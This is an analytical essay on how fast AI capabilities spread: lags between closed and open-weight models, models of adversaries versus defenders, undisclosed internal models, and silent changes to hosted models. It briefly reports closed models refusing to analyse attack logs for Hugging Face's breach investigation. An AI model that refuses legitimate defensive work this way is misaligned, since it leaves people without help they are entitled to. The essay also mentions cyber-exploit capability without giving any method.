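All these dates depend on the gap continuing to shrink by a steady percentage. Segreto gives a good reason to doubt this, since a lab can switch from annual flagships to frequent small updates only once. After that, it would need something new to shorten the gap further, such as faster training or automated research. For seven labs to produce a flagship a day between them, each would also have to average one a week, and customers and reviewers probably would not call most of those flagships.

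The estimated date of daily releases depends as much on which models a list includes as on the trend. On the list Tunguz used, major labs already release two models every three days, so under a slightly looser inclusion rule they might already release one a day. On Keenable's list, releases wouldn't become daily until about 2037 if they grew at the 2026 rate. Tunguz also found that large improvements of three points or more in the best score on Artificial Analysis' index came about three and a half months apart.

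Segreto then estimates how daily releases would affect capability. In the fastest scenario, each release improves capability by 0.5%, which compounds over 365 releases to multiply it by 6.2 in a year. This assumes that each release brings the same gain however soon it follows the last one. If a lab instead splits a year's research into 365 releases where it used to make 12, each will contain about a thirtieth as much progress, and the total for the year will be the same.

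## Measuring how fast a capability spreads

A count of releases doesn't show how long the leader's rivals take to catch up. For that, analysts measure a lag. They choose an earlier group of models and a later one, most often closed models and open-weight ones, and calculate

lag = D − T

D is the release date of a model in the later group, and T is the first date on which any model in the earlier group scored at least as high.

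For an open-weight model, D is the day the weights came out, even if the model launched earlier. T is also a public release date, so the measured lag is too short whenever a developer used a closed model internally before releasing it.

The formula also works for other pairs of groups. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

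### GLM-5.2 on two indexes

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. Its ECI is 152.72 in Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026. The best closed model in October 2025, GPT-5 Pro, scored lower, at 150.48. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scored higher, at 153.43. The lag, measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro to that of GLM-5.2, is therefore 210 days.

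yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the same formula to Artificial Analysis' index. There the first closed model at GLM-5.2's level was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, so the lag is only 103 days. The two indexes combine different benchmarks, and they disagree about how good GLM-5.2 is compared with closed models. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 is 3.5 points ahead of it.

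The 210 days also depend on an uncertain score. GLM-5.2's 90% interval runs from 149.02 to 159.70, and the closed model it matches changes several times along the way:

| If GLM-5.2's ECI were | First closed model at that level | Release date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149.02 to 150.00 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 313 |
| 150.01 to 150.48 | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 252 |
| 150.49 to 153.43 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 210 |
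| 153.44 to 154.72 | GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 187 |
| 154.73 to 155.85 | Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 131 |
| 155.86 to 157.91 | GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 103 |
| 157.92 to 159.70 | GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 54 |

So the lag could be from under two months to more than ten. That range is probably too wide, because the table varies only GLM-5.2's score. Gemini 3 Pro has a very similar interval, from 150.88 to 160.43, which suggests that recent models share much of the uncertainty. If Epoch AI later raised all their scores, the 210-day lag might not change. A better method would draw plausible scores for all models together, calculate the lag, and repeat this many times.

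The closed frontier also rises in steps, which can distort a comparison between two open models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.41 and a lag of 153 days behind Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5.2 scores higher, yet its lag is 57 days longer. Both scores fall within the three-point jump from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, so both models are compared with Gemini 3 Pro, and the one released later has the longer lag. This difference doesn't show that open developers lost ground that spring.

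The same effect understates the lag for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. R1 scores three points below o1 but above every closed model released before o1, so the formula matches it with o1, which came out only 34 days before R1.

### Waits that are still running

GLM-5.2 scored 0.71 points below Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag of 210 days doesn't mean that it caught up. As of 16 June, no open-weight model in the table had yet matched Gemini 3 Pro. The next table counts forward from the closed models. When a developer released two leading models on the same day, the table lists the better one.

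| Closed model | Release date | First open-weight model at its level | Wait in days by 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | None yet | 210 so far |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None yet | 187 so far |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | None yet | 131 so far |
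| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None yet | 103 so far |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None yet | 54 so far |

(Epoch AI's table has no access label for GLM-5.1, which came out on 7 April. Counting it as open would shorten the waits for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro by 13 days.)

Averaging only the finished waits gives too low a figure, because the unfinished ones include the capabilities that are hardest to match. Suppose open models match three closed models after 100, 150 and 200 days, and two others remain unmatched after 250. The finished waits average 150 days, but the median of all five is 200 and will stay there however long the last two take.

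Statisticians call an unfinished wait "censored". Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, treats each unfinished wait as "at least this long". It would suit a long list of models, but it works less well on a short one like this, where a single release such as Kimi K2.6 can end two waits at once.

The bias is worst for recent models. A closed model released 100 days ago can't have a finished wait longer than 100 days. If an analyst plots finished waits by the closed model's release date, the line will fall towards zero at the right-hand edge even if open models are catching up no faster than before. Plotting each lag by the open model's date avoids this, so the backward-looking lag is fairer for comparing years.

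However, the backward-looking lag is slow to reflect a widening gap between closed and open models. If a closed developer released a far better model tomorrow, the lag of the latest open model would not change. The jump would affect the measured lag only when an open model reached part of the new range, perhaps a year later.

The lag of open models behind closed ones is shortest on the day an open model sets a new record, then grows daily until the next open record. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind when it was released on 20 April. On 15 June it was still the best open-weight model in the table, and closed models had reached its level 209 days earlier. The current lag is therefore usually longer than the release-day figure.

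### The estimates from 2026

For general capability, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

Four months is probably a low estimate. Epoch AI also put the average gap at 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The formula above gives 173 days for Kimi K2.5 and 153 for Kimi K2.6, or between five and six months. Epoch AI evidently averages differently, so its four-month figure shouldn't go in the same column as lags calculated with D − T.

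Epoch AI later estimated longer lags in two narrower fields. In October it estimated that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its Cyber ECI, was six to seven months behind closed models. In September it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, which asks models questions on 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for cybersecurity, finding the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Commey adds that the institute's tests from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. Outsiders can't easily check whether the gap narrowed, because the institute didn't publish the earlier results model by model. The newer evidence combines 70 narrow tasks with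 longer attacks on only a handful of simulated networks, and the institute considers the evidence from those attacks weaker.

The longest estimate comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning the public can't see the questions. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. This gave about 110 lags. Open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. On both kinds, the gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

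### Why the estimates differ

Open models lag less on public benchmarks than on private ones. This fits the suspicion that open developers tune their models to tests more than closed developers do, since nobody can tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The 17-benchmark study speculates that the lag is even longer on real work than on private benchmarks, because the big closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

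There are also reasons to think the private figure is too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this may have helped closed models reach some thresholds early. Testers also usually try more closed models than open ones. The first model to cross a threshold tends to have had a lucky score, and testing more closed models gives them more chances of one.

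The choice of index can even reverse the trend. Here are the lags of three open-weight models in months, with the closed model each one matches. The first column of lags comes from Epoch AI's June table and the second from yaroslavvb:

| Open-weight model | On Epoch AI's index | On Artificial Analysis' index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.4 (o1-mini and o1-preview) | 9.8 (Claude 3 Opus) |
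| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8.5 (GPT-5) | 2.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3.4 (GPT-5.4) |

From DeepSeek-V3 to GLM-5.2, the lag doubled on one index and fell by about two thirds on the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the shortest lag recorded on Artificial Analysis' index, but on the ECI it wasn't the best open-weight model when it came out.

For older models, the ECI is probably the better guide. Artificial Analysis' current index consists of tests that are hard for today's models, and yaroslavvb notes that models from 2023 score so low on it that their order is unreliable. The ECI also includes easier tests, which can separate weaker models. This is not a reason to prefer the ECI for 2026, when both indexes had plenty of suitable tests and still disagreed by a factor of two or more. The safest reading is that open models were between three and ten months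 behind in 2026, and further behind in some fields than others.

### The forecast of a zero gap

Around the middle of 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on Artificial Analysis' index. The lags had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reaches zero on 3 December 2026.

The title was partly a joke, because when Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag on the headline index was falling largely because of coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures, they had slipped a little further back.

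The forecast's date has passed, and no open-weight model had matched the closed frontier by then. The forecast had already looked unlikely for cyber capability, because Epoch AI's estimate implied that open developers would have to close a gap of at least six months in the seven weeks after 16 October. For general capability, they would have had to match Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174.

A falling line also implies something about relative speed. If v is the rate at which each group's best score rises, measured over the same range of scores, then

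change in lag per month = 1 − v(open) / v(closed)

To go from 9.8 months behind in December 2024 to level in December 2026, open developers would have had to move through the same scores about 1.4 times as fast as closed developers had. That is possible for a while, because a follower can read published research and train on the leader's answers. But those advantages shrink as the follower gets close and can't put it ahead, whereas a straight line would put open models ahead by January 2027. Anyone who extends the line should explain why the gap would keep changing at the same rate.

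### Lag between models and delay for people

How long people wait for a capability depends on what they can access, so a lag of 210 days doesn't mean that anyone waited 210 days. Programmers with access to Google's API could use Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, so GLM-5.2 gave them no new capability, though it may have been cheaper or given them more control. Someone in a country that Google doesn't serve may have waited the full 210 days, or longer if they couldn't get the hardware to run GLM-5.2. A spy agency that had stolen a closed model's weights wouldn't have waited at all.

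Access to a hosted model may also be of little use for a particular job. To investigate its break-in, Hugging Face's team tried closed models through commercial APIs before turning to GLM-5.2, an open model. The closed models refused, apparently because the evidence, more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's wait for a model it could use for this job therefore ended with GLM-5.2, even though better closed models had been on sale for months. Commey cautions that nobody tested how other models would have done.

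Affordable access to a capability also spreads at its own speed. According to Commey, the AI Security Institute estimated that running one long simulated attack at advertised prices would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A chart of lags shows DeepSeek V4 Pro as some months late, but it may be the first model worth using for an attacker or defender with a small budget.

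### Commey's model of who waits

Commey's model compares how long two groups wait for a substitute when a developer restricts an AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for one, while most distributed defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, do not. A substitute is anything good enough for the task, and ways to get one include building it, stealing it, buying access through an intermediary and waiting for a competitor's release.

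Each group's waiting time follows an exponential distribution, which means that its chance of finding a substitute in the next week is the same however long it has already waited. The rate λ sets that chance, and the average wait is 1/λ. The probability that a group has a substitute by time t is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance of a substitute within one year is 61% for adversaries (1 − e^(−0.95)) and 50% for defenders (1 − e^(−0.70)).

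To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each one spends with a substitute and gives later time less weight, using a discount rate ρ:

discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This always increases with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries have the higher λ. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, an average advantage of about two months. At these values of λ, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

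Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once, so the group least likely to have a substitute already gains the most. At the one-year mark, release raises the defenders' chance of having the capability by 50 percentage points and the adversaries' by 39. Other rates can reverse this result. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, so release raises the adversaries' chance by 3.7 times as many points as the defenders'.

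None of this settles whether a developer should release a model. Small-time attackers, who have almost no other way to get the model, gain the most from a public release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey combined these factors in a larger calculation, run under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them and permanent restriction in 18%. But the share for permanent restriction ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely Commey varied the assumptions, so these percentages are weak evidence about the real world.

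The same approach applies to programmes such as Project Glasswing, which give selected defenders a model early. The head start counts only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the early window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's deployment rate of 2.5, a three-month window works 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%. Even an endless window would work only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute before the defenders have finished. Faster deployment would do more than a longer window.

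The rates are assumptions, but replacing them with measured lags would be a mistake. Commey warns that the lag between releases, the time an actor needs to get a substitute, and the time until an attack or defence is in place are separate. An analyst who took the four-month lag between models as the adversaries' average wait for a substitute would set λ at 3 per year and conclude that they had a 95% chance of getting one within a year, whereas Commey's rate gives 61%. A better estimate would need records of when particular groups first used a model, which most chronologies don't include.

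The model also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. In practice, a single event often gives both groups a substitute. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, adversaries and defenders could download it on the same day, and after that they differed in how quickly they could use it.

### Cheaper training and the leaders' advantage

Capabilities can also spread without anyone sharing a model, because training an equally good one keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to classify images from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such drops in cost to better chips, which provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms, which need less computation to reach the same result.

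The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget, including a leader's, buys better performance each year. By the time a small developer can afford last year's best model, the large developers usually have better ones, so they stay ahead even as capabilities spread.

DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an example of the access effect. It scores almost the same as GPT-5 on the ECI and came out eight and a half months later. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, but Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the true ratio could be very different.

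The two effects together explain how a lag can stay constant while training gets rapidly cheaper. Suppose the cost of any given level of performance halves every h months for everyone, and a follower always spends 1/k as much as the leader, whose own budget doesn't change. The follower then reaches each level when the cost has fallen by a factor of k, so

lag = h × log₂(k)

Pilz and colleagues cite research in which the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years and better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months. A follower with half the leader's budget would be six and a half months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 22 months behind. Both lags would stay the same as long as the ratio between the budgets did. The rates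 are too old to apply to today's language models, but other steady rates would also produce constant lags, so a steady lag of five months is no evidence that capabilities have stopped spreading.

In practice, the leaders have raised their budgets faster than other developers and keep some of their best methods secret, which would lengthen the lag. Releasing a model's weights shortens it, because others can then use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues note this exception to their starting assumption that people can use only the models they train themselves.

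Followers can catch up completely where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings a useful improvement. Followers also appear to catch up on a saturated benchmark, even if they remain far behind on harder work, so the analyst should drop saturated benchmarks from the calculation.

For dangerous capabilities, the access effect may matter more than the distance to the leader. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity at the time, but that lag didn't protect users whose browsers hadn't been updated. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers will usually discover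 such capabilities first, and that the time before others can reproduce them is a chance to prepare defences. They add that in some fields, particularly biology, even a better model may not be enough to defend against attacks made with a weaker one.

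## Finding models and changes that never appear as releases

Defenders' time to prepare for a dangerous capability starts when a developer first has it, which can be months before a release. A table of releases omits internal models, which developers use but have not released. It also omits changes that developers make to a model without renaming it, and copies that spread without a release. Outsiders can identify some of these events, but for internal models they depend mostly on what developers choose to disclose.

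### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI disclosed several internal models by publishing the models' work in mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported in February that the company had run an internal model on ten research-level problems. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. On 2 September, Astra was still awaiting a broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

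By then OpenAI was also using another internal model. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this model had settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started the work after hearing rumours on 1 September, and the model's agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them began.

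On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. OpenAI didn't name the model used for the manuscripts, but the words "internal frontier model" in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* link to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the model is probably the one in that announcement.

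The October release is unusually informative because OpenAI also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 9% of them therefore led to something worth publishing. The share it fully solved is lower, since some manuscripts report only partial progress. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they didn't depend on a large team of agents or an expert guiding each proof.

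An outsider still can't tell when OpenAI finished training the model, how much computing power that took, or how good the model is at anything besides mathematics. The model has no ECI score, and one can't be calculated from 372 successes in a single field.

The cryptography disclosure of 5 December gives outsiders much less information. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said this was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the models or algorithms, or disclose their methods and exact discovery dates. Their separate discoveries are some evidence that neither company is far ahead of the other in this field, though they may have found different weaknesses or needed different amounts of human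 help.

The US government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, so a chronology can record that each company had such a model by that day. It shouldn't list the models as still unreleased, because the companies said only that they were unreleased when tested, and either company may have released its model since.

Anthropic could be more open in July because its findings didn't affect any system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) names the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and both targets, a digital signature scheme called HAWK and a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. A compiler can therefore attach the result to an existing row. Developers have good reason to publish less about more serious findings, so the public record may be thinnest for the most important capabilities.

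### How long models exist before the public gets them

*Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (Thompson, 2026) records several delays between when a model was available in the laboratory and when the public could use it without approval. Thompson gives only dates, so the descriptions of the starting points are added here.

| Model | Start of the count | Public access | Days |
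|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 29 May 2020, research paper | 18 November 2021 | 538 |
| GPT-4, in ChatGPT | 31 August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | 195 |
| GPT-4, by API | 31 August 2022, end of training | 6 July 2023 | 309 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24 February 2026, internal date | 9 June 2026 | 105 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 29 March 2022, research paper | None by 15 June 2026 | 1,539 so far |
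| Gato (DeepMind) | 12 May 2022, research paper | None by 15 June 2026 | 1,495 so far |

These intervals don't all start from the same kind of event. Those for GPT-3, Chinchilla, Gato and GPT-2's staged release start when the developer publicly announced the model. Each model existed before then, so the true intervals are longer.

GPT-4's count begins at the end of training, but OpenAI's system card, the document on risks and testing that it published with the model, gives only the month, August 2022. Thompson counts from the last day of that month, so 195 days is the minimum and 225 the maximum. The end date is also debatable, because some people were already using a version of GPT-4 without knowing it. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March 2023 that its new Bing search engine, which it had opened to some users five weeks earlier, ran on a version of the model.

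Fable 5's start date is the least well supported. Thompson doesn't give a source for 24 February or say what happened inside Anthropic that day. The date falls shortly before Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview, an earlier model, so the 105 days may start with one model version and end with the release of another. Even if the date belongs to Fable 5, Anthropic may have kept training the model until June, in which case the February version was probably weaker than the one released. The row should mark the start date as "reported" until someone finds Anthropic's own record of it.

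An average of these cases would not describe a typical model. Thompson chose significant delays, so short ones are missing, which biases the average upward. Models that a developer built and never mentioned are also missing, and some of those would have had the longest intervals, which biases it downward. Nobody outside the companies knows which bias is larger.

Competition also affects which internal models become known, and when. OpenAI said rumours that others had solved two famous problems helped prompt its September effort. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after hearing about their work. Without that competition, the model might have stayed unknown for longer.

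### Why leaders can look closer to their rivals

Lags calculated from release dates leave out how long each developer held its model back. If H is the time between a model's existence and its release, then

lag between models' existence = lag between releases + H(leader) − H(follower)

GLM-5.2 came out 210 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Suppose Google had held its model for 105 days before release and Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 for 20. Z.ai would then have reached that level 295 days after Google, and the public record would understate the lag by 85 days. The 210-day figure would be right if both companies had held their models equally long.

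The bias therefore depends on leaders holding models back for longer than followers do. They probably do, because a leader has less to lose by waiting and more new risks to test for, while a follower gains attention by publishing at once. But we lack good data on how long followers hold models back, so the size of the correction is a guess.

The same problem affects comparisons of scores. At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, an internal model 105 days ahead of its developer's public one would score about four points higher. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at 8 points. If closed developers' internal models were four points ahead of their public ones, and open developers had no such lead, the real gap would be 12.

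Epoch AI's tables can't correct for this, because most unreleased models aren't in them. One exception is AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system that Epoch AI labels "unreleased". It has no ECI score, so it doesn't appear on charts of the frontier, but the table gives it a version release date of 8 May 2026. A compiler who counts every dated row would wrongly record it as a release.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

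A released model can change too. Developers sometimes put new weights behind an old API name, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and that calls for a new model version in the table. Other changes leave the weights alone but still alter what users get:

| What changes | What users may notice | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Another model answers some requests | Name both models and the kind of request |
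| Reasoning settings | Better or worse answers, or a different wait | Add a dated settings note |
| Tools, such as web search | The product can do new tasks | Record the tool separately from the model |
| Safeguards | The model refuses more or fewer requests | Add a dated safeguards note |

Fable 5 passes some sensitive questions to an older model, which Iacono identifies as Claude Opus 4.8, so a test of "Fable 5" can measure a mixture of the two. If Fable 5 alone would score 80% on a set of security questions, Opus 4.8 would score 60%, and 30% of the questions go to Opus, the published score will be 74% (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60). That score will change if Anthropic adjusts the safeguards that redirect questions.

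In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were increasing safeguards on commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave no dates or model names. A researcher who repeats a cryptography test next year may get a lower score even if the model's weights have not changed.

### Iacono's audit of 40 studies

Only seven of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit identified a model precisely, so the other 33 are hard to use as evidence of capability. Iacono also counted the days from the release of the newest model each study tested to when the study appeared. The median was 281 days, the middle half ran from 75 to 478, and the full range was 11 to 939.

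The newest model tested had a median age of 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints, which researchers post before peer review. But in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest model was between 455 and 722 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor, and only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

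A compiler who dates a capability by a study's publication could therefore easily be nine months late. The entry should give the test dates and the model's release date separately. If the study says only "ChatGPT", the compiler can't link the result to a specific model version. Iacono used the public release date of the model family in such cases, though the model that answered may have been newer.

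Iacono chose the studies for variety, found candidates with AI help and coded them alone, so the figures can't show how common these problems are across the field. Iacono also describes a much larger audit, *Frontier Lag* by Gringras and Salahshoor, which covered more than 18,000 records and found that few reported the reasoning mode used. Even a careful researcher can't always identify the exact version of a model. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT and couldn't see which version was answering.

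### Detecting changes by repeated testing

An outsider can look for silent changes by repeatedly sending a model the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical version of this in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected many answers to each prompt from a company's API and compared them with answers from a reference copy of the model. If the two sets differed by more than chance would explain, the API was probably serving something else. They tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and the answers from 11 didn't match those from the weights Meta had published.

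This method works best for open-weight models, where the tester can run a trusted copy. For a closed model, the only reference is the model's own earlier answers, so the test can detect a change after the first measurement but can't show whether the version first measured was the one the developer had announced.

A simpler check is to compare scores over time, but small changes are hard to tell from noise. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 questions right one month and 72% the next. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

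√(2 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 200) = 0.043

The drop of 8 percentage points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two. The same drop on 500 questions would be 3.0 standard errors, which is good evidence of a change. Someone who tests every week at the usual 5% error rate should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it's worth repeating a surprising result before adding it to the record.

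Finding a change doesn't show that the model got better or worse. The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in the March 2023 version to 2.4% in the June version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking. The test detected a real change in behaviour, but it was poor evidence of lost ability. A good yes-or-no test includes questions with each answer, and the tester should keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

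### Transfer without a release

A capability can also spread beyond its developer without a release, and the evidence this leaves depends on how it spread. Someone may leak or steal the weights, or a rival may train its own model on the original model's answers.

A public leak of model weights is the easiest to date because people can see when the files appeared, as happened with the first Llama model. If a thief keeps the weights private, there is no such public date, and the developer may discover the theft late or never, and may not announce it. If the developer does announce it, the row should list the date of the theft separately from the date of discovery, and say whether anyone has confirmed that the thief could run the model.

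Training on another model's answers is even harder to record, because the resulting model looks like an ordinary release. Its release date is correct, but a short lag behind the original model may then be weak evidence that its developer could have reached that level alone. Accusations of such training need their own field and a grade for the evidence, since two models can also give similar answers because they were trained on the same public data.

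Outsiders usually can't check what went into a model. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By his account, OpenAI said the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer his question about training. A chronology should therefore record that question as open.

Anyone who learned the details of the cryptographic weaknesses found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models might be able to exploit them without access to either model, so the companies restricted access to the findings as well as tightening security around their most capable models.

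### A partial repair

Compilers can fill some of these gaps in five steps.

1. Give each internal model a "known to exist by" date, taken from the earliest dated evidence. It is a latest possible date, because the model may be much older. Subtracting it from the release date gives the minimum interval between existence and access.
2. Check the system card when the model comes out. It may say when training ended or when staff began using the model, and the "known to exist by" date can then move earlier.
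3. Look for disclosures that the law requires. The AI Act's notices to the European Commission can fall due before a model is released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both go to officials and not to the public, so compilers will mostly have to wait for published lists and summaries.
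4. Run a fixed set of questions on important hosted models every month, and save the full answers along with the identifier, settings, access route and date.
5. Publish a statement of what the chronology leaves out. It should give the date of the last search, explain that internal models appear only if someone disclosed them, and list the hosted models that nobody tests for silent changes.

Here is the first step applied to the disclosures of 2026:

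| Model | Known to exist by | Evidence | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's First Proof model | 20 February | OpenAI's post | Not identified with a release |
| Astra | August | OpenAI's ten results | Awaiting broad release on 2 September |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September | OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work | Unreleased on 6 October |
| Anthropic's cryptography model | 2 December | Government announcement, explained on 5 December | Unreleased when tested |
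| OpenAI's cryptography model | 2 December | Same | Unreleased when tested |

The third row gives a minimum interval of 35 days, assuming the September and October results came from one model. The compiler should leave the end of that interval open until OpenAI says which release the model was, rather than assume it was the company's next strong release. The last row could describe the same model as the third, so the table can't show how many internal models OpenAI had.

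Iacono suggests tying each test result to a snapshot, a date and a configuration, as in "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 without web search." That statement will stay true, while "AI scores 68%" may be false by the time it is printed.

### Reporting internal models to governments

Governments could learn of internal models much earlier if developers had to report them. The cryptography case is the best argument for requiring this. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses first, so officials could urge a faster move to safer standards before the companies explained anything in public. A government that learned of such a capability only on release day would not have had that time.

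The case also gives developers an argument against mandatory reporting, since both companies say they reported promptly and neither mentions a law that required it. But outsiders can't check how promptly they reported, because the companies withheld the dates. Both also had strong reasons to cooperate, because their own systems relied on the affected cryptography. A developer might be slower to report a model that mainly threatened other people, or one whose disclosure would delay a profitable launch.

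One of the main objections to required reporting is that it would delay releases. Thompson warned that the US executive order of 2 June guaranteed the public a new minimum wait for frontier models while China kept advancing. The order guarantees no such wait, because it is voluntary for developers and its 30 days are a maximum. The worry is still reasonable after the government's request to limit GPT-5.6. But a law can require developers to report a model without requiring them to get permission to release it.

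Developers can also object that reports would expose trade secrets and give spies a list of targets. This is a good reason to keep weights, training methods and details of dangerous findings out of routine reports. A useful report could cover only when the model passed a specified capability test, who inside the company uses it, and what protects its weights.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials may misuse what they learn. Anthropic said the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not give specific details of the government's concern, and a developer that expects such treatment has less reason to be frank. Written reasons for any restriction and a quick appeal process would reduce this risk but not remove it.

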